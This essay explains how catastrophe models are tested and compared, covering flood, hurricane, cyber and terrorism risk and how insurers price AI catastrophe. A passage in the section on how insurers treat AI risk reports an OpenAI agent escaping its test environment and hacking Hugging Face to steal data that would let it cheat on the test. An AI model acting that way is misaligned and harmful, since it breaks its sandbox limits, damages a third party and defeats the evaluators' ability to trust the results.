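Past losses need adjusting for changes in prices, wealth and population before they can be used to test a model's estimates. In *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, Pielke, Landsea and colleagues give the example of the 1938 New England hurricane, which did $306m of damage. By 1995 prices had risen almost twelvefold, real wealth per person had risen 2.2-fold, and the population of the coastal counties it struck had slightly more than doubled. Multiplying by all three gives a loss of $16.6bn for the same storm in 1995, compared with $3.6bn when adjusting for inflation alone.

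Pielke and colleagues also argue that a model can match events closely and still have no skill. In the 1880s a forecaster announced each day whether there would be a tornado and was right 96.6% of the time. Announcing "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. By the same standard, a catastrophe model is only worth having if it predicts losses better than a simple calculation from adjusted past losses. Suppose that calculation predicts $100m for a storm that costs an insurer $150m. A vendor must then be wrong by less than $50m to beat the baseline, so a prediction of $175m would beat it and one of $200m would only equal it.

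### Flood models and 47 years of claims

Such independent tests are rare because vendors publish little of their output. American flood insurance is an exception. The federal National Flood Insurance Program provides more than 90% of residential flood cover, and it publishes its claims since 1978 and the loss estimates that vendors supply when it buys reinsurance. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) uses these data to test the estimates from the programme's three vendors, KatRisk, Verisk and Moody's RMS, and then compares four other models with those three.

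They restated each year's claims in 2022 prices, scaled them to the number of policies in 2022, and divided the annual average by the total cover in thousands of dollars. They divided the vendors' average annual losses the same way. A result of $2 means the insurer can expect to pay $2 a year for every $1,000 of cover.

The models' event sets include floods far worse than any in the claims. Dusseau and colleagues fitted a curve to the 47 years of claims, estimated that the worst year was a 1-in-152-year loss, and left out modelled losses beyond the 150-year level. With those losses removed, the models averaged $1.80 and the claims averaged $1.74, a difference of less than 4%. KatRisk's figure was $1.50 and Verisk's was $1.80. The model average also included figures from RMS, which supplied only coastal losses.

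The size of the difference depends on that cut-off and which years of claims are counted. Dusseau and colleagues also give a rate of $2.63 for the models with no cut-off and $2.37 for claims from 2000 to 2024 alone, so four comparisons are possible.

| Models' average | Against claims for 1978–2024 ($1.74) | Against claims for 2000–2024 ($2.37) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the 150-year loss ($1.80) | 3% higher | 24% lower |
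| All losses ($2.63) | 51% higher | 11% higher |

The cut-off is reasonable, since it would be unfair to fault a vendor for simulating floods too rare to appear in a 47-year record. The right period is harder to choose. Society for Risk Analysis' *Research Sheds Light on Why the National Flood Insurance Program* (2025) reports that eight storms, all since 2004, account for more than half of the programme's claims. Starting in 2000 keeps all eight and drops 22 quieter years. The longer period has more data, but Dusseau and colleagues acknowledge that it understates today's losses, because they could not adjust for places that have insured houses now but had none during earlier floods. Climate change has probably made floods worse since the early years, while newer flood defences have reduced some of the damage.

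Even 47 years is too short a period to measure the average annual loss precisely. In both the Verisk and KatRisk models, the standard deviation of a single year's loss is about $5.4bn. If years are independent, the standard error of a 47-year average is $5.4bn divided by √47, or about $0.8bn, which is about a third of the $2.3bn average. A perfect model could easily have missed the claims by 20%, so the match to within 4% is partly luck. The match is good evidence that the three vendors' estimates are not wrong by a factor of three, but weak evidence that they are right to within a few per cent.

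The claims also leave part of each model untested. Losses beyond the 150-year level account for $0.83 of the models' full rate of $2.63. The record therefore can't be used to check almost a third of the average loss, including the part that matters most to an insurer's survival. Dusseau and colleagues point out that the average and the extreme losses come from the same curve, so an average that disagrees with history casts doubt on the extremes too. Agreement with history is much weaker evidence that the extremes are right.

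### Two outliers

Five of the seven models have published rates for Florida, and four of those rates are between $1.81 and $2.75. The fifth, from Karen Clark & Company, the firm Clark later co-founded, is $0.17, about one-thirteenth of Verisk's. Part of the explanation is the firm's damage functions, which limit inland damage to 56.8% of a building's value in 15 feet of water, compared with 72% and 73.7% in two other models. At that depth, the difference lowers losses by less than a quarter, so unless the functions diverge much more in shallow water, most of the gap must have another cause. Dusseau and colleagues suggest the cause is the firm's treatment of storm surge, which spreads a peak water level across low ground instead of simulating how the water flows. They could not test the $0.17 rate against claims, so the case against it is that it differs so much from the other models' rates.

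The other outlier is First Street, a company whose flood estimates appear on property websites such as Zillow. Its national estimates are roughly twice as high as others, though the ratio depends on the comparison. Inside the official 100-year floodplain, its rate is $11.69, 1.5 times the $7.82 average for the federal programme's vendors. For all single-family homes in the country, its estimate is $20.3bn a year, 2.9 times an estimate from KatRisk's model. First Street's rate is higher in only 17 of the 48 states compared, so the national gap comes from a few states, including Florida and South Carolina.

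These comparisons cover different sets of property. First Street's floodplain figure covers 4.1 million homes, insured or not, while the vendors' figures cover the 1.6 million with federal policies. First Street calculates losses before deductibles, and the vendors calculate them after. The vendors also include the contents of buildings and demand surge, which First Street appears to leave out. Dusseau and colleagues list five mismatches and say that together they make First Street look closer to the vendors than it is. But they cannot quantify any of the five, and two of the three they consider most important raise First Street's rate.

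A simpler check supports their conclusion more firmly. First Street's figures imply that 1.09% of properties flood in an average year, while the federal claims imply 0.79%. The federal rate should be higher, because 57% of residential policies are in official floodplains, compared with 4% of all properties. Some owners with minor damage may never file a claim, but that would have to be very common to reverse the result.

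Agreement on a total can also hide local errors that cancel out. Across Florida's ZIP codes, one model's rates explain at most 47% of the variation in another's, and for one pair of models only 10%. In some ZIP codes, one model's rate is near zero and another's is almost $100. A national insurer can tolerate local errors because they can cancel out across its policies, but they could mislead a family using the same model to choose a house.

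### The arithmetic of quiet years

Floods happen every year, so flood modellers can at least test an average. For a disaster that has never happened, the only evidence is the number of years without one. If the annual probability is p and years are independent, the chance of n years without the disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value of p at the 95% level if it makes that chance less than 5%.

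| Annual probability | Chance of 30 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 3% | 40% | 99 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

Thirty years without the disaster are therefore enough to reject an estimate of 10%, but they do little to distinguish 1% from 3%. Someone who initially thought those two estimates equally likely would, after the 30 years, think there was a 65% chance that the lower one was right. If the disaster then struck in year 31, that would fall to 38%, so a single bad year would outweigh the previous 30. According to WTW, an insurance broker, insurers who had great confidence in their model call such a year bad luck, while those who had little replace the model. The arithmetic supports a response between these two, depending on how much other evidence the insurer had for the model.

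Insurers can make up for a short record by combining data from several places. Thirty years of records from ten coasts with independent weather provide 300 years of data in total. Forecasters can't do this for a worldwide AI catastrophe, because they have only one world to observe. Past years are also weak evidence about the risk, because the AI systems in use then were much less capable than the ones forecasters are worried about.

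Waiting until 2030 will also do little to settle the dispute between the tournament's experts, who gave AI catastrophe by then a probability of 0.35%, and its superforecasters, who gave it 0.01%. If no catastrophe occurs, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 99.65% and the superforecasters 99.99%, so the result would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by about a third of one per cent.

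### Tuning a model to the events that test it

Vendors build their models knowing which disasters have happened. *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025) reports that before Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, vendors had overestimated the strength of the levees, underestimated how much commercial property was at risk and not fully allowed for storm surge. They have since added surge to their models. Models had concentrated on the coast, but in 2024 Hurricane Helene did much of its damage through flooding far inland, around Asheville, North Carolina.

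Once a vendor has revised a model in response to Katrina, reproducing Katrina's losses no longer tests the model. A model with dozens of adjustable settings can match five large storms in many ways, and each may give a different estimate for the sixth. WTW therefore asks modellers to show not only a good fit but also that no other plausible model would have fitted the past equally well, and to give a reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

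The usual safeguard is to set some events aside, build the model without them and then test it on them once. If the vendor changes the model after a poor result and tests it on the same events again, those events have helped to build the model. This safeguard is hard to apply to rare disasters because there are few events to spare. Eight storms account for more than half of federal flood claims, so reserving four of them for the test would leave only four large ones to build the model from.

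The flood study is not a clean test of this kind, because the claims were available to the vendors. Dusseau and colleagues took their method of adjusting old claims from Verisk's 2020 comparison of its own model with past losses, and First Street lists aggregate federal flood claims among its data. This doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model to the claims, but a reviewer should find out whether anyone did before counting the 4% match as independent evidence.

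The same problem arises when an AI developer trains a system on examples from the tests that later measure its safety, or when a forecaster adjusts a method until it would have predicted the last three years of progress. In both cases, only results obtained after the system or method is finished count as a test.

### Simulated frequencies and real probabilities

If a vendor simulates 10,000 years and finds ten with losses above $100bn, the annual probability of such losses in the simulation is 0.1%. The real-world probability is the same only if the vendor has left out nothing important. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, say modellers constantly make this assumption but seldom state it. They call the simplified world where it is true "model-land."

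They divide forecasting tasks into two kinds. In a weather-like task, the forecaster uses the same method hundreds of times and soon sees where it fails. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change so much before the next one that old results no longer apply. Forecasting ordinary hurricane losses is close to the weather-like kind, while forecasting a 1-in-250-year loss or an AI catastrophe is climate-like.

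For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts say openly how much they trust the model. The United Nations' climate panel did this in 2013. In its models, 90% of the simulated global temperatures for 2100 fell within a certain range, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. This raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger change than most improvements to the models would have made.

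For rare events, even a small doubt about the model can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a simulation gives an annual probability of 0.1%, and a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that it omits something which would make the true figure 2%. Allowing for that possibility roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. Simulating another million years would not reduce the reviewer's doubt. Adding detail to the model might not help either. Thompson and Smith warn that extra processes can make a complex model less accurate, and that adding whatever was missing after each surprise does not prepare the model for the next one.

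Thompson and Smith still think tests against the past are worthwhile, because a poor result can show convincingly that a model is inadequate. They object to treating a good result as proof that the model is adequate.

### What AI forecasters can score

Most of the AI forecasts with known outcomes concern what the technology can do. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI benchmarks and competitions. On standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI systems went on to reach, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. For these three results and the Olympiad, the experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that is valid only if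 the results were independent. The same advances in language models contributed to all four, so together they are little more evidence than a single result.

Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which favours such rules, just as the rarity of tornadoes favoured always forecasting "no tornado" in Victorian times. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

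Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI, though not in every case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against a result of 82%) and for the combined annualised revenue of three leading developers ($16bn, against $30.4bn). *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem comparable to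 the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasters can learn from such results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier series of benchmark forecasts in which machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. It recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would make at least part of AI forecasting more like weather forecasting.

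Intermediate steps towards harm are more informative than benchmarks. Epoch AI's participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own systems in 2025. They gave a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, 60% to a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, and 65% to a rise from low to medium for systems' ability to act autonomously. All three rises happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April. These risk levels are convenient data, but they are not independent because OpenAI defines them, assigns them and can remove them.

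Counts of incidents and cyber losses could test scenario models more directly. The invented hacking model described earlier, with 100 attempts a year and a 2% success rate, implies two successful attacks a year. If attacks are independent, five or more in one year have about a 5% chance, so two such years running would be strong evidence that an input was too low. Counting attacks is difficult because a victim may not know that the attacker used AI, and reports can rise because more people use AI or because journalists have started looking. A reviewer would want a rate per system or per user, much as Dusseau and colleagues needed a rate per $1,000 of cover. Even an accurate count of $50m attacks would be of little use in estimating the chance of a $50bn one.

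### From short-term accuracy to catastrophe

Benchmark forecasts test the first step in most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, which is that developers will build highly capable systems. In the example of the two assessors, that step accounted for only 13% of the gap between their estimates, and later steps, such as whether safeguards hold, accounted for the rest. Better-chosen questions could test some of those later steps. But on many of the tournament's short-term questions, people who feared AI and people who did not gave similar answers, so no outcome could have favoured either group.

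Epoch AI found something similar in its own group. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Skill at ordinary questions may also not carry over to unusual ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans at conventional questions, but researchers do not yet know how quickly that success declines on other types.

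Recorded evidence is most useful when forecasters have said in advance how it would change their estimates. The institute's 2026 panel did so by giving separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. A reviewer who concludes from the benchmarks that progress is rapid has good reason to rely more on the rapid-progress forecast. But benchmark results cannot settle whether that forecast's 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is right.

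## Cyber and terrorism models as a closer comparison

Hurricanes may be the wrong comparison for AI. They have a long historical record and stable physics, and they do not adapt to defenses such as sea walls. AI systems change within months, and some of the harms they could cause involve people who look for weaknesses that defenders have missed.

Recent events support this objection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Mythos passed 68.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, a record at the time. Within weeks, OpenAI released a model that did even better, according to the BIS, a bank owned by central banks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it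 grows about eightfold during a one-year insurance policy. They expect actuarial models based on past losses to lag permanently.

Insurers also cover cyberattacks and terrorism, which involve intelligent opponents, changing methods and few past catastrophes. Their experience with these risks is a fairer test of whether catastrophe modelling can help with AI risk.

### Modelling an attacker

A cyber model has three main parts, according to *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter with the vendor CyberCube. Frequency is how often an event occurs, footprint is which companies it affects, and severity is how much each company loses. Because there is no long record of cyber catastrophes, CyberCube builds the event set by asking who might attack, by what methods, and through which technology. The worst events involve a single point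 of failure, a technology on which many companies depend. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) gives the recent example of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many of the world's websites use.

The estimated loss can depend heavily on the assumed footprint. Suppose 10,000 insured companies use one cloud provider, and a long outage costs each affected company $500,000. A vendor that expects 80% of them to be affected estimates a loss of $4bn, while one that expects most to switch to a backup, leaving 20% affected, estimates $1bn.

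Terrorism modellers work from possible targets and weapons. Engineers can calculate fairly well what a given bomb would do to a given building, but modellers rely largely on judgement to estimate how often someone will try an attack and which target they will choose if the obvious one is well guarded.

Ransomware gangs have already shown how quickly an opponent can make a model out of date. They used to encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. When companies responded by keeping better backups, the gangs also began stealing data and threatening to publish it. By the third quarter of 2023, more than 90% of ransomware claims involved stolen data, according to Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025). A model calibrated on the cost of restoring files would have left out much of the new loss.

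Vendors can also overlook accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Guy Carpenter noted afterwards that the vendors' models did not account for accidents of this kind. Insurers' losses were limited because companies restored 90% of their systems within 12 hours, and most policies pay only for interruptions longer than that.

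### Three vendors, one portfolio

For *Behind the Firewall*, Guy Carpenter ran three vendors' models on the same portfolio, which represented the world's $16.6bn cyber insurance market in 2024. It adjusted the models' settings to make the results comparable.

| Return period | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $24.9bn | $9.3bn | $6.7bn | 3.7 |
| 200 years | $45.6bn | $24.1bn | $20.1bn | 2.3 |

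The coefficient of variation across cyber vendors' estimates is about 0.7 for the 50-year loss and 0.5 for the 200-year loss, compared with Heitfield's average of 0.31 for hurricane losses in Florida ZIP codes. The measures differ, since Heitfield used average annual losses and seven models, but cyber vendors do not seem to disagree many times more than hurricane vendors do.

Oddly, the ratio is larger for the more common loss. CyberCube's 50-year loss is higher than either of the other vendors' 200-year losses, so the dispute is partly about how often a loss of around $24bn should occur. This will take many years to settle from experience. A Cyence executive rightly says in the study that each year without a major event is informative, but one quiet year shifts the odds between a 1-in-50 and a 1-in-200 chance by only 1.5%.

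The vendors agree most about data theft, which has many precedents. They disagree more about cloud outages, which CyberCube considers about as costly as ransomware and Moody's considers much less costly. Guy Carpenter attributes the overall gap mainly to different footprints and partly to different frequencies. Its earlier study, *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), examined which features of the insured companies drive the gap. Revenue mattered most, especially for extreme losses, according to the version published by ICMIF, a federation of mutual insurers.

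Incomplete customer data can affect loss estimates as much as the choice of vendor. The cyber insurer Coalition describes tests in which some models' 200-year losses changed by between −55% and +35% when details such as a company's name or industry were missing. That is a threefold range, wider than the gap between the three vendors.

The estimates also rose without a catastrophe. Guy Carpenter's 2023 study put the 200-year loss at $15.6bn to $33.4bn, and a year later the range was $20.1bn to $45.6bn. Larger companies had bought more cover and all three vendors had released new versions of their models, but the published ranges do not show how much each change contributed. Guy Carpenter concedes that "all models remain untested in terms of large-scale catastrophe events."

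For the United States alone, Guy Carpenter (2025) used an updated Cyence model to put the 1-in-100-year loss from a single cyber event at $9.9bn, or 105% of a year's premiums. That is 2.5 to 3 times what NotPetya, a destructive malware outbreak in 2017, cost insurers in 2025 terms. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter (2019) estimated $14.6bn, when the market was much smaller. But that figure covered all losses in a year and came from a different vendor's model, so the lower recent figure is not evidence that the danger has shrunk.

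### Revising the models as attackers gained AI

In their 2024 paper, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube predicted that AI would let criminals attack more companies at once and stay hidden for longer, making attacks more frequent and more widespread. They also expected defenders to have an advantage, because legitimate security firms would have better AI and more data. They thought the gap between well-defended companies and the rest would probably widen.

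After the Mythos announcement, CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) expressed less confidence that defenders would stay ahead for long. The company's latest catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode, which simulates a period when attacks are easier to carry out or attackers are less restrained. CyberCube suggested that both might now be true. The mode is a sensible way to prepare for a changing hazard, because an insurer can switch to it without waiting years for new claims. But someone still has to judge when to switch and whether the higher frequency is high enough.

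CyberCube also published probabilities for a sudden deterioration within a year. It gave a 25% chance that claims would exceed the insurer's plan by 10% of premiums, a 10% chance that they would exceed it by 20%, and a chance in the low single digits that they would exceed it by 30%. In 2019, as criminals began renting out ransomware, American cyber insurers' claims rose by an average of 30 percentage points of premiums, and the insurers recognised the full extent only when they saw the annual accounts. One such year does not refute CyberCube's estimate, because if the chance is 3% a year, a decade will include at least one such rise about a quarter of the time.

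Weiss gave actuaries similar advice in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, a 2026 article in their professional magazine that suggested revisiting the frequency assumptions in catastrophe models. A consultant quoted in Insurance Business' *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* expects claims to become more frequent before they become more severe. If so, small claims could provide an early test of the revised models. Prices have not reflected much alarm so far. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports that rates fell for a fourth consecutive year.

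### Asking insurers to cost one attack

Modellers can avoid having to predict an attacker's choices by specifying the attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The Treasury has collected data from insurers each year since 2016, and now asks them to estimate the losses from a hypothetical attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that all but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and that at least 90% respond.

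The scenarios are specific. The 2024 exercise specified a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday, along with the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Each insurer had to find its policies in the affected area and estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, which restores service within 168 hours.

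Every insurer estimates the cost of the same event, so the answers avoid the mismatched definitions that make AI risk surveys so hard to compare. However, the Treasury receives only combined, anonymous results, so it cannot ask a particular insurer to explain an outlying figure. Insurers also estimate the event's cost but not its probability, so nobody can calculate an average annual loss or a return period from the results.

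Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose a similar annual exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate many of the kinds of loss involved, such as those from a massive cyberattack. The exercise would also be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4m to $7m a year to run. Trout and colleagues likewise suggest commissioning AI scenarios through the terrorism programme, or through British regulators and the Lloyd's insurance market. A reviewer could use such scenarios as fixed test cases for comparing AI risk models.

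The proposal has limits, some of which it acknowledges. An AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, while the terrorism scenarios concern particular places and a limited set of consequences. Insurers also have no special skill in valuing human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. According to the proposal, underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes, but a cost estimate alone cannot do this, because the cost of an absurd scenario can also be calculated carefully.

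### Adding probabilities to written scenarios

*Dark Speculation*, the earlier paper by Carpenter and colleagues, supplies the missing probability, since its underwriters would estimate rates as well as costs. They would combine the two in a compound Poisson model, in which events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each draws its loss at random from a distribution. If N events occur in a period, with losses Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is:

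X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Suppose the writers describe an AI-assisted attack on power grids, and underwriters estimate a rate of 0.02 a year and an average loss of $50bn. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50bn = $1bn a year. If losses follow an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are steadily rarer, the chance of losing more than $100bn in a year is about 0.3%. If the writers then think of another catastrophe, with a rate of 0.005 a year and an average loss of $200bn, the expected loss doubles to $2bn a year and the chance of losing more than $100bn roughly doubles too. An analyst who counted only past events would have put both figures at zero.

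Carpenter and colleagues compare their process mathematically with such a history-only baseline. They find that their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates, under assumptions they consider reasonable about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios. Their analysis also supports having the writers and underwriters work separately. Writers who had to defend a probability might drop their strangest ideas, and underwriters who had helped invent a story might find it too convincing.

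The result still depends on the underwriters' judgement, just as SaferAI's cyber risk models depend on experts' judgement. A detailed scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the rate harder, because the chance of a caesium bomb at one particular corner in Atlanta is practically zero. To supply a rate, an underwriter has to decide what class of events the scenario represents, such as radioactive bombs in any American city. A wider class has a higher rate but includes attacks with very different losses.

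The simplest version of the model also assumes a constant rate, so the objection about hurricanes applies again. At a constant 0.02 events a year, the chance of at least one event in five years is about 10%. If the rate starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, the chance is 46%. Carpenter and colleagues extend their framework to risks that change over time, but no one can work out from the formula how fast the rate is rising.

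### How insurers treat AI catastrophe in 2026

Insurers currently manage AI catastrophe risk more through policy wording than through models. Trout and colleagues say most of their exposure is "silent", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may owe claims they never priced. Many insurers are now excluding AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that state and federal officials form a working group before the current exclusion wording becomes entrenched.

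*AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum that CyberCube published in September 2026, predicts that insurers will exclude AI from ordinary property and casualty policies where they cannot price the risk. It predicts that cyber and specialist insurers will cover AI explicitly, perhaps with a sublimit, which caps the payment for one kind of loss within a policy. Some insurers may also sell separate AI policies.

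Modelling is less advanced. In April 2026, CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* still urged modellers to start treating AI providers as shared points of failure, although Trout and colleagues report that three companies account for more than 80% of deployments. CyberCube's September framework sorts AI events into six families, including bad automated decisions and failures of the AI supply chain, but gives no probabilities for them. It includes a grid of the six families and 11 types of insurance policy, in which each insurer has to work out which combinations it covers.

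One event in the framework shows why insurers cannot simply extend their cyber models. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat on the test. No criminal or hostile state had ordered the attack. Cyber policies often distinguish malicious acts from accidents, a distinction that Laux and colleagues point out AI blurs. To include such an event in a model built around human attackers' motives, insurers would have to add another kind of actor.

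Claims data are of little use so far. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that it is not in the top 20 in insurance claims. Allianz, a large insurer, says most insurers are not equipped to track AI losses and record many of them as cyber or product liability claims. AI's low ranking in claims could therefore reflect either a small risk or poor labelling, so a modeller could not safely calibrate on these data.

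Insurers can tolerate such uncertain models because they can limit what they owe. They can raise prices when a policy expires, cap payments or refuse to cover a risk. These measures protect the insurer but don't make a catastrophe less likely, and they leave the losses with businesses, victims or the government. Trout and colleagues warn that an event with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers. The government would then need an estimate of risks that insurers had declined to price.

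## Judging estimates that rest on expert opinion

A government that agreed to cover AI losses would rely largely on experts to estimate how likely those losses are, much as terrorism modellers do for the rate of attacks. A reviewer can seldom check such estimates against events, but can check how the organisers chose the experts, questioned them and combined their answers. A well-documented case from insurance is the five-year hurricane forecast that the vendor RMS introduced in 2006. The forecast, which originated in a meeting of four scientists, raised expected losses by about 40% in Florida and along the Gulf Coast.

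### Four scientists in Bermuda

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80bn, according to Clark (2009). Until then, vendors had generally based their storm rates on the average over a century or more. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, by Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat of RMS, explains why the company wanted an alternative to that average. About 180 hurricanes struck the United States between 1900 and 2005, enough to estimate a long-run average but too few to show whether the rate had recently changed. Atlantic hurricane activity had been higher since 1995, and scientists disagreed about why. Earthquake modellers often put such disputes to a panel of experts, but meteorologists rarely did.

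In mid-October 2005 RMS brought together Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders. It asked them how many hurricanes would form in the Atlantic, strike the United States and affect the Caribbean over the next five years, and how long the current period of high hurricane activity would last. According to Boissonnade and colleagues, the scientists expected US landfalls to be about 20% above the long-run average for weaker hurricanes and 35% above it for major ones. They thought the active period would last at least another 10 to 15 years.

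*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) describes a less orderly meeting. Elsner wanted to discuss a fifth question, where the storms would go, because his research suggested that activity would shift north towards the Carolinas. The facilitator said there was no time. The scientists produced four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean, which raised the expected number of major landfalls from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. "We were just winging it," Elsner said later. By 2010, two of the four scientists no longer supported the estimates, while Knutson stood by his.

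RMS divided the national increase among regions after the workshop and assigned most of it to Florida. A newspaper investigation, summarised in The Royal Gazette, concluded that RMS had added its own regional projections to the experts' consensus. This step could matter as much as the national rate. If the national rate rose by 35% but Florida's share of landfalls fell from 40% to 30%, Florida's own rate would rise by only about 1%. A Florida homeowner's premium therefore depended on a regional judgement that RMS had made without the scientists, as well as on the national increase they had agreed on.

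The forecast affected prices before RMS had finished the model. In December 2005 A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said it would test them against the five-year view. St. John reports that insurers needed another $82bn to pass. The two other main vendors soon offered short-term models too. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2008), EQECAT's raised loss estimates by 35% to 37% and AIR's by 40%, though AIR cut its increase to 16% in 2007. AIR was telling clients that it considered only its long-term model credible, even though offering a short-term model made it seem to agree with the other two vendors.

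### Florida's objections and RMS's defence

RMS submitted the five-year model to the Florida Commission in 2007. Howard Eagelfeld, a member of the Commission, told Claims Journal that the Commission's reviewers had doubts about how RMS selected the meteorologists and about some of the questions it asked them. The reviewers also could not verify that the elicitation method was acceptable. In their draft report, which St. John describes, they asked why RMS had invited so few scientists. RMS withdrew the model in May 2007 and went back to its long-term version in Florida.

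Eagelfeld said that no rule absolutely excluded a five-year model, but that the Commission required sound scientific practice. RMS thought the rules themselves were the obstacle. It told Claims Journal that Florida's standards had not been written for models that went beyond the long-term average.

The company's chief executive, Hemant Shah, defended the forecast in a letter, which Pielke (2010) reproduced and criticised in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune*. Shah wrote that scientists agreed hurricanes had become more frequent but not by how much, so RMS had asked them. He said it had consulted 17 experts over the years and had shielded them from the commercial consequences of their answers. He added that the same approach would have given below-average forecasts in the quiet 1970s and 1980s, and that RMS gained nothing by overstating the risk.

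Shah was right that insurers cannot avoid judgement by using the long-run average, because doing so assumes that the next five years will resemble the past century. Keeping experts away from the commercial side is also sensible, but it can leave them unaware of how their estimates will be used. Elsner became uneasy on realising that RMS wanted numbers to put into its software, and a scientist who had known this beforehand might have insisted on more caveats, or on the question about location.

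Shah also argued that the forecasts had stayed "remarkably consistent" even when the experts and scientific models changed. This may be because the forecasts were right, or because the method left the panels with little influence over the result. Pielke, an environmental scientist who took part in one of the later panels, found evidence for the second explanation.

### How 39 models decided the answer

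In October 2008 RMS gathered seven experts in Miami. It had Tony O'Hagan, a British statistician, ask them to rank 39 statistical models that RMS would then run, rather than give storm numbers themselves. Each expert used 30 tiddlywinks to show their preferences. The panel's choices lowered the expected number of major landfalls from about 0.9 to 0.8 a year, which cut the excess over the long-run rate by more than a third.

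Pielke thought the 39 models were biased upwards, and another participant, Judith Curry, had no confidence in any of them. RMS said the experts were free to choose the long-term average, but Pielke told St. John that they were "strongly encouraged not to do so."

Pielke later ranked the same 39 models with a random number generator and got almost the same forecast. To see how this can happen, suppose the models' forecasts average 0.8 major landfalls a year with a standard deviation of 0.15. If seven experts scatter 210 tiddlywinks among the models at random, the weighted average has a standard error of 0.15 divided by √210, or about 0.01, so almost every random panel will give a forecast between 0.78 and 0.82.

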